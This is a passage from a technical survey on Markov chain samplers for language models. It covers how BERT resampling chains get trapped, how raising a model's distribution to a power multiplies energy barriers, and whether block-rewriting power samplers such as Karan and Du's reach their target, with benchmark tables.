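Some of these chains, which ran for up to 50,000 sweeps, produced the same sentence for 5,000 sweeps in a row. Even for an 11-token sentence, the shortest in the study, this is 55,000 updates, more than five times the length of a whole run by Sana and colleagues. This implies a stronger trap than the string of fifteen full stops, which BERT's predictions would change in up to 0.3% of updates, or up to 165 times in 55,000. The catalogue's 30 chains ran for about 15,000 sweeps in total, so they could easily have missed basins that a chain rarely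 enters but then stays in for thousands of sweeps.

The researchers solved this problem by occasionally restarting the chain. After each sweep, it returned to a text made entirely of mask tokens with probability ε = 0.001, or once every 1,000 sweeps on average. The chance of going 5,000 sweeps without a restart is then below 1%, and the long periods without edits disappeared. The researchers discarded the first 1,000 sweeps, then kept one sentence every 500 sweeps to make the samples roughly independent.

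Restarts also change what the chain samples. If the chain takes much longer than 1,000 sweeps to leave a basin, that basin's share of the samples depends mainly on how often a chain that starts from masks enters it. This may differ from the basin's share in the long-run distribution of the chain without restarts. The samples therefore show what BERT produces within about 1,000 sweeps of starting from masks.

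The researchers also checked convergence by starting chains from 20 Wikipedia sentences, half with high scores under BERT and half with low ones. The two groups' scores soon became similar. This is a weak test, since two chains can have similar scores while in different basins.

The samples resembled BERT's training text by several measures. The researchers collected 5,000 sentences of 11 tokens and ranked the words by frequency. The rank correlation with the training text was 0.75, compared with 0.48 for the Metropolis-Hastings method of Goyal and colleagues. The samples contained slightly too many nouns and too few verbs and prepositions.

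The researchers then asked 1,016 people to rate sentences from 0 (very weird) to 100 (completely natural). Their regression gives these average ratings:

| Source | 11–12 tokens | 21 tokens | 37 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 78 | 73 | 74 |
| Single-token resampling | 67 | 57 | 53 |
| Metropolis-Hastings | 53 | 35 | 26 |

Longer sentences from BERT were rated less natural than shorter ones, while length hardly affected the ratings of Wikipedia sentences. Ratings also fell steadily as chains moved away from the Wikipedia sentences where they started. The fluency of a sentence early in a run may therefore come from the starting text.

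The Metropolis-Hastings chain probably did worse because its energy is a poor measure of how natural text is. Wikipedia sentences tended to score worse than BERT's own samples, and the sentences with the best scores were often repetitive or full of names, with phrases that supported each other. A chain that samples accurately from this energy will spend much of its time in basins around such sentences. Consecutive samples from the Metropolis-Hastings chain were also more alike than those from plain resampling.

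Goyal and colleagues had found the opposite ranking. Their raters gave Metropolis-Hastings samples from BERT-base a coherence of up to 2.05 out of 4, compared with 1.23 for samples from plain resampling. The later study suggests that the rankings differ because the earlier work concerned translation and used much shorter chains. Translation can't fully explain the difference, because these ratings were for sentences generated without a source text. Chain length may explain why Metropolis-Hastings did worse in the later study, but not why plain resampling gave Goyal and colleagues little more than scrambled words when nearly the same procedure on the same model later gave readable sentences. Such results evidently depend on details of the set-up that the papers don't identify.

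### Larger models and longer texts

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. The largest masked model that Sana and colleagues tested, RoBERTa-large, has 355 million parameters. They ran their trap search and coupling experiment only on the smaller base versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

Two studies of other models point to similar problems. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) tried Wang and Cho's sampler on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeBERTa. The sampler often produced repetitive text, or passages that each made sense but were unrelated to one another. Each run had only 500 iterations, too few to show how long a repetition would last.

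*Empowering Masked Diffusion Models to Self-Correct with Leave-One-Out Transformers* (2026) used a newer kind of model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. The sampler then redrew groups of tokens, and at high temperature it occasionally inserted an improbable word. This made the context worse for nearby words, and the text could drift into a repetitive state and stay there, which suggests that a higher temperature can lead a chain into a trap as well as out of one. Accepting only draws at least as probable as the token they replaced prevented the collapse. But with this rule, the chain searches for good text instead of sampling from a distribution.

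Most of the texts in these studies have between 11 and 45 tokens, about the length of a sentence. The main experimental sign that longer texts are harder to mix is the shift of the RoBERTa boundary towards higher temperatures, but this doesn't show whether escape times grow exponentially with length. Embedding-based detection can also miss trapped chains when texts are long. If a chain stayed in its basin, rewriting the details of a document but never changing its language or subject, its embedding might still drift enough to avoid being flagged.

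## What does sharpening a distribution do to its barriers?

Sharpening a distribution by raising it to a power α multiplies all its energy barriers by α. At α = 4, a barrier of 10 nats becomes 40 nats, and the exponential factor in the escape time grows from e^10, or about 22,000, to e^40, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. Sharpening can also make barriers that were negligible in the original distribution large enough to matter.

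### The power distribution

The power distribution of a language model p gives each text x a probability proportional to p(x)^α, with α greater than 1. (The fast-mixing theorem uses α for a different quantity, the sum of influences.) If one text is ten times as probable as another under the model, it is 10,000 times as probable under the power distribution at α = 4.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sampling from this distribution to improve the reasoning of a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Developers usually improve reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Several studies suggest that this training mainly makes the model produce solutions that already had a high probability. If so, sampling from a sharpened base model should bring similar gains without further training or answer checking. On competition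 mathematics, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 49.6% of problems correctly with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with Karan and Du's sampler at α = 4, and 78.5% after reinforcement learning. A later section covers whether such samplers reach the power distribution.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) show in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that the link with reinforcement learning is exact for one particular reward. A common form of reinforcement learning maximises the average reward r minus β times a penalty for moving away from the base model p. The optimum is proportional to p(x) × e^(r(x)/β). If the reward is β(α − 1) ln p(x), this equals p(x) × p(x)^(α−1), which is p(x)^α. Rewards for correct answers don't have this form, so the derivation doesn't show that ordinary reinforcement learning produces a power distribution.

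### Low-temperature decoding is something else

Low-temperature decoding also sharpens a model. It writes from left to right, raising each next-token distribution to the power α = 1/τ and rescaling it to sum to 1. Karan and Du point out that many people take this to be the same as sampling from the power distribution, and they give a two-token counterexample. Their probabilities add up to only 0.9, but the point survives in a version that adds up to 1. Here the model can produce three texts:

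| Text | Model | Power distribution, α = 2 | Low-temperature decoding, τ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| ba | 0.275 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| bb | 0.275 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The power distribution squares the probability of each complete text. Texts that start with *a* get a weight of 0.45² = 0.203, and texts that start with *b* get 0.275² + 0.275² = 0.151, so *a* is the more likely first token. Low-temperature decoding instead squares the total probability of each first token, which gives *a* a weight of 0.45² = 0.203 and *b* a weight of (0.275 + 0.275)² = 0.303, so *b* is more likely.

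Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derive the exact relation between low-temperature sampling and the power distribution. To get the power distribution, multiply each token's low-temperature weight by a factor ζ, which is calculated by raising the probability of each possible completion after that token to the power α and adding the results. In the example, *a* has one certain completion, so its ζ is 1. The two completions of *b* each have probability 1/2, so its ζ is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2. The two methods agree on the last token because nothing is left to complete.

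Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a later paper also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, state that the power distribution and low-temperature decoding can be arbitrarily far apart even for texts of two tokens. Suppose the first token is *a* with probability 1% and *b* with probability 99%. Only one token can follow *a*, while 50,000 equally likely tokens can follow *b*. At α = 4, the power distribution starts with *b* less than once in a million times, whereas low-temperature decoding starts with *a* about once in 100 million times.

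Barriers depend on the energy gaps between complete texts. Under the model in the table, *ab* has 0.49 nats less energy than *ba*. The power distribution doubles this gap to 0.98 nats, but low-temperature decoding shrinks it to 0.29. The rule that barriers grow by a factor of α therefore doesn't hold for the distribution that low-temperature decoding produces.

If a model's predictions are consistent, a chain that resamples one token at a time, given all the others, at temperature τ = 1/α has exactly the power distribution as its long-run distribution. This works because every option for the redrawn token completes a whole text, as it does for the last token in left-to-right writing. BERT's predictions are not consistent, but its run at τ = 0.1, where the passage about rabies barely changed in meaning for thousands of steps, still gives a rough idea of what α = 10 does to a chain.

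### Every barrier grows by a factor of α

Raising a probability to the power α multiplies its logarithm by α, so the energy of a text becomes

α × U(x) + constant

Sharpening multiplies every rise along every route by the same factor, α. The route with the lowest peak therefore stays the same, and its barrier grows from Γ to αΓ. In the exponential law, the factor e^Γ becomes e^(αΓ), the original factor raised to the power α.

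The chain of three texts took an average of 88 seconds to cross its 10-nat barrier at 1,000 steps per second. Crossing takes 22 days at α = 2 and about 30 million years at α = 4. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests exponents up to 16, which would raise the barrier to 160 nats.

Sharpening also makes small barriers harder to cross. Before sharpening, a chain accepts a rise of 3 nats about one time in 20. At α = 4 the rise becomes 12 nats, and the chain accepts it about one time in 163,000. A basin in which the chain used to move easily can therefore split into several smaller ones. Even for the swap from "lives" to "lived", which raised the energy by only 0.4 nats, the acceptance probability falls from 0.67 to 0.20.

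Sharpening raises the energy barriers but doesn't change the number of edits a chain has to search through. With uniform proposals, the edit from "San Francisco" to "San Angeles" happens about once in 14 billion steps before sharpening and about once in 3 × 10²⁴ steps at α = 4. Energy then accounts for 44 of the 56 nats in the logarithm of that number, and the search accounts for the other 12. Sharpening therefore brings the chain closer to the conditions of the low-temperature theorems, which leave out the search factor.

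Sharpening can remove part of single-token resampling's advantage in the search. In the earlier 20-token example, the chain drew the token it needed about once in 200 updates, because the model gave that token a probability of 0.1. If a single rival has the other 0.9, the token's probability at α = 4 falls to about 0.00015, and the chain draws it about once in 131,000 updates. If nine rivals have 0.1 each instead, the token's probability stays at 0.1.

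### Barriers that entropy had hidden

In the all-pairs model of two languages, mixed texts are numerous enough to cancel the energy barrier as long as J is 2 or below. Sharpening replaces J with αJ but leaves the number of mixed texts as it was. The table shows what happens to a text of 100 tokens with J = 1:

| α | αJ | Energy barrier (nats) | Free-energy barrier (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
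| 2 | 2 | 50 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 62.5 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 75 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 100 | 33 |

At α = 1, this chain mixes in about 460 updates. At α = 4, it takes about 10¹⁷ updates on average to get from one language to the other. Testing the sampler on the original model would not reveal this slowdown. Sharpening also lets much weaker dependencies cross the threshold, since at α = 4 any J above 0.5 is enough.

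Sharpening multiplies an existing free-energy barrier by more than α. For J = 3 and 100 tokens, going from α = 1 to α = 2 doubles the energy barrier from 75 to 150 nats, but the entropy that offset most of it stays the same, so the free-energy barrier rises from 11.5 to 81 nats.

The neighbours-only model has no such threshold. If J rises from 1 to 4, a text of 100 tokens still mixes within 893,000 updates, according to the bound given earlier. So mixing should slow down abruptly at some value of α if a language model resembles the all-pairs model, and more gradually if only neighbouring tokens constrain each other.

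### Starting in the wrong basin

Sharpening also makes a trapped chain's samples less representative of the target. If two basins are alike except that the texts in one have 5 nats more energy, the relative weight of the worse basin is e^(−5), or 0.007, at α = 1 and e^(−20), or 2 × 10⁻⁹, at α = 4. A chain that starts in the worse basin behind a 10-nat barrier gets out after some tens of thousands of steps at α = 1, but at α = 4 it stays for any run of practical length, so every sample comes from a basin that has almost no probability under the target.

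In this case a trapped chain was already almost entirely wrong at α = 1, so sharpening mainly makes the error last longer. When the basins are more evenly matched, sharpening also makes the error larger. If the gap is 0.5 nats, the worse basin holds 38% of the probability at α = 1, so a chain that never leaves it misses the other 62%. At α = 4 the basin holds only 12%, and the chain misses 88%.

A chain can easily start in the wrong basin, because sharpening moves probability from broad basins to narrow ones. Suppose one basin is a single text with an energy of 20 nats, and another is a million texts with an energy of 28 nats each. Under the model, the broad basin is 335 times as probable as the narrow one, so a text sampled from the model is almost always in the broad basin. At α = 4, the broad basin has about 10⁻⁸ of the probability. Starting from a text decoded at low temperature, as Karan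 and Du do, doesn't reliably fix this, because low-temperature decoding also favours beginnings with many possible continuations.

Sharpening can create traps of this kind where none existed. In the all-pairs model with J = 4 and 1.2 nats of extra energy for each token in language B, a chain that starts in B moves into A without meeting a barrier. Setting α = 2 doubles J to 8 and the extra energy to 2.4 nats per token, which creates a basin in B. For 100 tokens, the free-energy barrier to leaving this basin is about 35 nats, although the basin has only about e^(−240) of the target's probability.

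When the texts are solutions to problems, Zhou and colleagues suggest thinking of the basins as different lines of reasoning, such as a proof by induction and a proof by contradiction. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* that strong sharpening can trap a sampler in plausible but wrong reasoning, often because of an early mistake, while weak sharpening leaves the probability spread over many mediocre answers. These samplers rewrite whole endings instead of single tokens, so their barriers differ from those calculated here, as the next section explains.

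### When α is very large

As α grows without limit, the power distribution concentrates on the most probable text, and sampling it with local moves becomes a poor search for that text. The chain accepts every edit that lowers the energy and rejects every edit that raises it, so it stops at the first text that no single edit can improve. If it starts in the Los Angeles basin, it finds the most probable sentence about Los Angeles, even if a sentence about San Francisco is more probable.

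Chains that rewrite endings show the same tendency. Talwar and colleagues ran Karan and Du's sampler for 400 steps at several values of α. As α increased, the chains stagnated more, and acceptance came to depend almost entirely on whether the new text was more probable than the old one.

Even a perfect search for the most probable text might not find a good answer. Karan and Du got their best results on mathematics at α = 4 rather than at higher values, and they note that the most probable text need not be the best reasoned. One reason is that each additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, which gives short texts an advantage that sharpening increases. Talwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to match the power distribution directly, and the base version of the model collapsed to overly short answers. They used no Markov chain, so trapping can't explain the collapse.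 But their training method tends to settle on a few highly probable texts, so the collapse may exaggerate how strongly the power distribution itself favours short answers.

Repetitive text can also be probable without being good, as the strings of full stops on BERT showed. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) ran Karan and Du's sampler at α = 4 with Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. The chain took only ten steps for each block of text, so these figures may not hold for the power distribution itself.

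## Why do samplers that rewrite whole endings still get stuck?

A language model can rewrite the second half of a text as easily as a single word. A sampler that uses this move could replace an English text with a French one in a single step by cutting before the first word, without passing through a half-translated text. But it can still stay near one text for a very long time, because the acceptance rule rejects almost all large rewrites, and small ones leave the early decisions in place.

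### How the sampler rewrites a text

The sampler of Karan and Du builds an answer in blocks. For answers of up to 3,072 tokens, they use 16 blocks of 192 tokens and aim for the power distribution with α = 4. Each block goes as follows:

1. The model extends the text by 192 tokens, using low-temperature decoding at τ = 1/α.
2. The algorithm picks a cut position uniformly at random from the whole answer so far, including earlier blocks.
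3. It keeps everything before the cut, and the model writes a new ending up to the end of the current block, again at τ = 1/α.
4. The Metropolis-Hastings rule accepts or rejects the new text.

Steps 2 to 4 run ten times before the next block begins, so a full-length answer involves 160 proposals. If x is the old text and y the new one, the acceptance probability is

min{ 1, [p(y)/p(x)]^α × q(old ending)/q(new ending) }

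where q is the probability that the proposal writes a given ending after the shared beginning. The probability of choosing the cut cancels because every position is equally likely.

The average proposal rewrites half of the text, so the total number of tokens generated grows with the square of the length. Answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, averaged 679 tokens. Karan and Du calculate that their sampler generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding for an answer of this length.

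They warn that such chains can need exponentially many steps, especially from a poor starting text. The blocks are meant to help by starting each stage from a text that the previous stage has improved. But the early stages target a different distribution from the final one. In the earlier example with the texts *ab*, *ba* and *bb*, if each block were one token, the first stage would choose *b* 60% of the time, although under the power distribution over complete texts the first token is *a* with probability 57%. Only a later cut at the first token can correct this.

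### The rejection trap

The first trap is easiest to see if the chain always rewrites the whole text and the base model writes its proposals at ordinary temperature. In that case q equals p, and the acceptance probability simplifies to

min{ 1, (p(y)/p(x))^(α−1) }

At α = 4, the chain accepts a text that is 2 nats less probable than the current one about once in 400 attempts, and a text that is 10 nats less probable about once in 10¹³ attempts.

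Suppose the chain has reached the most probable text, x\*. No proposal can have a higher probability, so the minimum is always the second term. Averaging over everything the model might write gives

mean acceptance = Σ p(y) × (p(y)/p(x\*))^(α−1) = Σ p(y)^α / p(x\*)^(α−1)

The sum of p(y)^α is the normalising constant of the power distribution π, and it equals p(x\*)^α/π(x\*). Therefore

mean acceptance at x\* = p(x\*)/π(x\*)

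If the model gives x\* a probability of 10⁻¹² and the power distribution gives it 0.1, the mean acceptance rate is 10⁻¹¹. The chain then needs about 10¹¹ proposals to leave x\*, which takes about 3,000 years at one rewrite per second. A probability of 10⁻¹² is not unusual, since a 679-token answer has it if the model gives each token 96% on average.

These samplers can get stuck even when they don't have to pass through less probable texts. Suppose ten texts each have a probability of 10⁻¹² under the model and together hold nearly all of the power distribution's probability. The chain can move directly between any two of them, and it would always accept the move because their probabilities are equal. But the model generates one of the other nine only about nine times in 10¹² attempts, and the chain rejects nearly everything else. This resembles the earlier entropic barriers, where the chain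 would readily accept a move out but rarely found one.

From this, the conductance bound gives a mixing time of at least 2.8 × 10¹⁰ steps. An argument from one of Zhou and colleagues' proofs gives an upper bound. If π(y)/q(y) is at most M for every text y, each full rewrite has a probability of at least 1/M of acting as a fresh draw from the target, so the mixing time is at most M ln 4. Here M is 10¹¹, so the chain mixes within 1.4 × 10¹¹ steps, about five times the lower bound.

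Karan and Du's low-temperature proposals often reduce M because they produce probable texts more often. If the choice of each token didn't affect the probabilities of later tokens, low-temperature decoding would produce exactly the power distribution and the chain would accept every proposal, but in real text it does. Theodoropoulos and colleagues show that with these proposals, acceptance depends only on how concentrated the model's predictions are along the two endings. Each position contributes a factor equal to the sum of the next-token probabilities, each raised to the power α. At α = 4, this sum is 1 if the model is certain of the next token and 1/8 if two tokens are equally likely. If a new ending has ten more positions with two equally likely tokens than the old one and is otherwise similar, the chain accepts it about once in a billion attempts.

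Low-temperature proposals can also make the trap worse. In the earlier example where *a* had one continuation and *b* had 50,000, almost all texts from the power distribution at α = 4 start with *a*, but only 1% of the base model's texts do. A chain that starts from a text beginning with *b* and rewrites the whole text at each step needs about 100 proposals from the base model to reach *a*, but about 100 million from low-temperature decoding.

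Cutting late in the text avoids most rejections. The same identity holds for an ending after a fixed beginning, so if the model gives the last 20 tokens of x\* a probability of 0.3, the mean acceptance for that cut is at least 0.3. Some accepted proposals reproduce the old ending, but the chain can usually revise the last few lines of an answer. Rejection mainly blocks early cuts, the ones that could change the whole approach.

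### Decisions that the cut rarely reaches

The chain doesn't make many early cuts in the first place. Suppose an answer commits to a proof by induction at token 10. To try a proof by contradiction, the chain has to cut at one of the first ten tokens. In a text of 192 tokens, a uniform cut does this with probability 10/192, and ten proposals do it 0.52 times on average. The number falls as the text grows:

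| Block | Length of text | Expected cuts in the first 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 384 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 768 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 1,536 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 3,072 | 0.03 |
| All 16 blocks | | 1.8 |

About one run in six never makes such a cut. The cuts that do occur often come too early to be useful. Almost 30% of them fall in the first block, when the chain can compare the two approaches only by their first 192 tokens. Once the answer reaches its full length, there is about a 3% chance that any of the last ten proposals reopens the decision.

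This delay grows linearly with the length of the text, whereas the delays from energy barriers grow exponentially with barrier height. At full length, a cut lands in the first ten tokens about once in 307 proposals. That is far less than 10¹¹, but nearly twice the number of proposals in the whole run. The two delays also multiply, so if the chain accepts one in 1,000 of the early rewrites, it changes the approach about once in 307,000 proposals.

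### Cutting where the next token is uncertain

Zhou and colleagues keep Karan and Du's algorithm but change where it cuts. Their version, Entropy-Cut Metropolis-Hastings, uses the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. Entropy is zero when only one token is possible and high when many are plausible. It often stays high for several tokens after an important choice, so the method looks for the places where it rises. If hₜ is the entropy at position t, the jump is

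Δₜ = max{ 0, hₜ − hₜ₋₁ }

and the chain cuts at position m with probability proportional to Δₘ^β. Setting β to 0 gives uniform cuts. In the experiments β is 4, so a jump of 2 nats attracts 16 times as many cuts as a jump of 1 nat. The rule needs no extra passes through the model, which already produces the entropies when it scores the text.

The cut probabilities now depend on the text, so they no longer cancel in the acceptance rule. If the chain would choose a position with probability 0.2 in the old text but 0.1 in the new one, the acceptance ratio must be halved. Without this correction, the chain would generally converge to the wrong distribution. The chain also never cuts at a position with no jump, unless the whole text has none, so it might be unable to reach some texts. Zhou and colleagues note that adding a small constant to every position's weight, and allowing a cut before the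 first token, restores the guarantee of convergence.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, also cut more often where entropy is high, but they leave out the correction and describe their sampler as approximate. In the version with one proposal per step, 1.4% of the accepted moves had no possible reverse. For the variants that cut only within the current block, they found no detectable difference in average log-probability between their outputs and those of the uniform-cut sampler. But the uniform-cut sampler may itself be far from the target, so this result doesn't show that theirs is close.

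Variants that stay within the current block cannot change a decision from an earlier block. One of them solved 75.4% of the MATH500 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 75.8% for a variant that could cut anywhere. It did better on programming problems (62.2% against 60.4%) and worse on graduate-level science questions (38.4% against 42.4%). These are the best scores across several settings, so small differences mean little. A sampler can evidently score well without revisiting early decisions, which makes accuracy a poor measure of mixing.

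### What the reasoning-tree theorem proves

Zhou and colleagues prove an advantage for entropy cuts in a simplified model, the reasoning tree. Each path from the root to a leaf is a complete text of T tokens. At most positions only one next token is possible, but each path has k branch points where the text can continue in several ways. The first branch point is at depth b₁. The theorem compares the mixing times of two chains that work on the complete text, without blocks:

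- With entropy cuts, the chain comes within ε of the target in at most e^(2η) k ln(1/ε) steps, up to a constant factor. The number η measures how far the tree departs from perfect symmetry.
- With uniform cuts, the chain needs at least on the order of T/b₁ steps, provided that b₁ is at most T/2.

The proof of the first part uses the argument about fresh draws, since the chain cuts at the first branch point with probability 1/k and then rewrites every decision. For the second part, a uniform cut reaches the first decision with probability b₁/T, so a chain that starts on one branch tends to stay there. With perfect symmetry and eight decisions, the first at token 10 of 3,072, these arguments give at most 12 steps for entropy cuts and at least 89 for uniform cuts. If the first decision came at token 1,000 instead, T/b₁ would be about 3, and the theorem would show no advantage for entropy cuts.

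The result depends on four symmetry assumptions:

- The power distribution gives every path the same probability, to within a factor of e^η.
- The proposal gives every ending at least e^(−η) times the probability it would have if all paths were equally likely.
- Every branch point has the same entropy jump, and no other position has one.
- All the subtrees that start at the same branch point have the same shape.

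Perfect symmetry is the easiest case as far as rejection is concerned, although Zhou and colleagues call it the hardest because the chain has to explore many equally good paths. The first two assumptions limit the ratio π/q for a full rewrite to e^(2η), which rules out the rejection trap when η is small. In the example where x\* had a probability of 10⁻¹² under the model and 0.1 under the power distribution, the assumptions would require η to be at least 12.7 for proposals from the base model. The theorem's bound would then exceed 10¹¹ steps. The theorem therefore shows that entropy cuts solve the problem of late cuts when rejection is not a problem.

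Zhou and colleagues also say that if the power distribution puts nearly all its probability on one path, any version of the sampler finds that path quickly. The example with *a* and *b* contradicts this. It follows a construction from their appendix and puts nearly all the probability on one text that low-temperature proposals almost never produce.

### Do entropy jumps mark real decisions?

To test the cut rule, Zhou and colleagues generated one answer to each MATH500 problem. They chose five cut positions from the top tenth of entropy jumps and five from the bottom tenth, then generated 16 new endings from each. The number of distinct final answers divided by the number of endings was 0.63 for the large jumps and 0.47 for the small ones. Endings from the large jumps also differed more in wording, with an average edit distance of 0.287 of their length, compared with 0.216 for the small jumps.

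The effect is real but moderate. Sixteen endings gave about ten distinct answers after a large jump, and still gave seven or eight after a small one. The description doesn't mention matching the two groups by position, so part of the gap could arise if large jumps tend to come earlier, when more of the answer is still unwritten. The test also did not measure how often the chain accepts the new endings.

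In a second test, a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was given the text around each cut and judged whether a substantially different choice was possible there. It wasn't told which method had produced the cut. On MATH500, it labelled 19.6% of entropy cuts and 5.6% of uniform cuts as decision points. For programs written by another model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the figures were 29.0% and 9.3%. Entropy cuts therefore fell on decision points about three times as often as uniform cuts, but most were still not at decision points. Zhou and colleagues caution that the labels come from a single model and are imperfect.

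### Accuracy at the same cost

Entropy cuts had higher average accuracy than uniform cuts in all 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks, by 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. For two of the models, Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the differences were statistically significant and compared entropy cuts with best-of-N sampling. Best-of-N draws independent answers until it has generated at least as many tokens as the entropy-cut run, including that run's rejected proposals. It returns the answer with the highest average log-probability per token.

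The table gives the percentage of problems solved. HumanEval contains 164 programming problems, and AIME26 contains 30 problems from a 2026 mathematics competition. The last three columns come from a separate set of runs, so the two entropy-cut columns differ slightly.

| Model and benchmark | Uniform cuts | Entropy cuts | Best-of-N, ordinary sampling | Best-of-N, low temperature | Entropy cuts, second set |
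|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 72.1 | 78.3 | 75.7 | 74.4 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 60.3 | 58.7 | 49.1 | 61.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME26 | 9.5 | 13.1 | 10.4 | 4.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH500 | 79.5 | 80.2 | 78.2 | 74.4 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, HumanEval | 75.8 | 79.3 | 68.4 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME26 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.1 | 9.9 |

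The difference between entropy cuts and uniform cuts is statistically significant in only two of the six settings, MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and HumanEval with Qwen3-8B-Base. Uniform cuts did slightly better in one of the other four. Entropy cuts did beat ordinary best-of-N in all six settings, significantly in four, and beat low-temperature best-of-N in five. Extra tokens alone therefore don't explain the sampler's accuracy.

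Best-of-N is a somewhat weak baseline here because it picks the low-temperature answer with the highest average log-probability. On AIME26 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method solved 4.1% of problems, while a single low-temperature answer solved 6.2%. The gains from entropy cuts could come from faster mixing or just from a better search for probable answers. Talwar and colleagues argue that existing power samplers mainly improve the search, a claim the next section examines.

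### When the moves themselves are faulty

A chain can also get stuck because its code applies the acceptance rule incorrectly. Theodoropoulos and colleagues found such an error in implementations of Karan and Du's sampler that stop when an answer ends. In these implementations, the model writes only up to the current length, so a new ending can be shorter than the old one but never longer. A correct Metropolis-Hastings rule would reject every move to a shorter text, since the reverse move is impossible. These implementations can accept such a move because they compare the two texts only up to the point where the shorter one ends.

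In their example, a text has at most two tokens, each either *a* or *e*, and *e* ends the text. The model gives each token a probability of 1/2. At α = 2, the power distribution assigns 2/3 to *e* and 1/6 each to *ae* and *aa*. The single token *a* has probability zero because it is unfinished.

Suppose the faulty chain and a correct one both start from *ae*. Once the faulty chain rewrites the text from the beginning and the model writes *e*, the text has only one token. Every new ending after that can also have only one token, so the chain never returns to *ae* or *aa*. It moves at random between *e* and the unfinished *a*, and in the long run spends half its time at each. Its total variation distance from the power distribution tends to 1/2.

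The correct chain lets the model write up to two tokens, even if the current text ended after one. From *e*, it returns to a two-token text with probability 1/8 per step. Its distance from the target after N steps is 2/3 × (5/8)^N, which is about 0.006 after ten steps.

No energy barrier or rare proposal confines the faulty chain, and running it longer doesn't help. More generally, Theodoropoulos and colleagues prove that if a chain can never lengthen a text and keeps some minimum chance of shortening any text above a given length, its distance from the target is eventually at least the probability that the target assigns to texts above that length. Their correction fills the space after an ended text with blank tokens up to a fixed length, so that a later cut can remove the ending and let the model continue. They introduced it as part of a method, covered in a later section, that runs several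 chains at different values of α.

It is unclear how much this error affected published results. Answers from Karan and Du's sampler on MATH500 averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary sampling from the same model, so the error didn't leave them shorter than ordinary samples. But sharpening also affects length, so we can't tell from this comparison how long the answers would have been without the error.

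## Do power samplers reach their target in practice?

Power samplers usually raise accuracy on reasoning benchmarks, but they probably don't reach the power distribution in the few steps they take. Papers often conflate three claims: that the sampler raises accuracy, that it samples from the power distribution, and that this distribution is worth sampling from. The evidence is strongest for the accuracy gains and mixed on whether the distribution is worth sampling from. No study has shown that a power sampler samples from the power distribution of a real language model.

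### Gains in accuracy

Karan and Du tested their sampler on MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions). The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The last column is for the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low-temperature decoding | Power sampler | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
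| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
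| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

The sampler beat low-temperature decoding in all nine settings, by 1.5 to 14.7 points. But low-temperature decoding, which needs no Markov chain, achieved more than half of the sampler's improvement over ordinary sampling in eight of the nine. The two Qwen models have identical scores for ordinary sampling on HumanEval and GPQA, which may be a copying error.

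An independent replication, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran the sampler with the same α and number of steps on three other models and found smaller gains. On MATH500, the sampler scored 2.35 to 3.50 points higher than sampling at τ = 0.6. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, it had no consistent advantage, and in three of four comparisons it did worse than greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Answers could run to 8,192 tokens in 16 blocks, so the chain took ten steps for every 512 tokens instead of every 192. Too few steps could therefore explain the smaller gains.

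Models already trained with reinforcement learning seem to gain less. When Ji and colleagues ran the sampler on DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, its MATH500 score rose only from 49.2% to 49.4%. They suggest that the earlier training had already sharpened the model. The sampler can also lower accuracy. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for Qwen3-4B, ordinary sampling solved 82.0% of MATH500, compared with a previously published 76.2% for Karan and Du's sampler.

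### Variety between runs

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike. Karan and Du checked whether their sampler does the same by measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the sampler beat the reinforcement-learning model for every k above 1. It also beat the base model until the two converged at large k.

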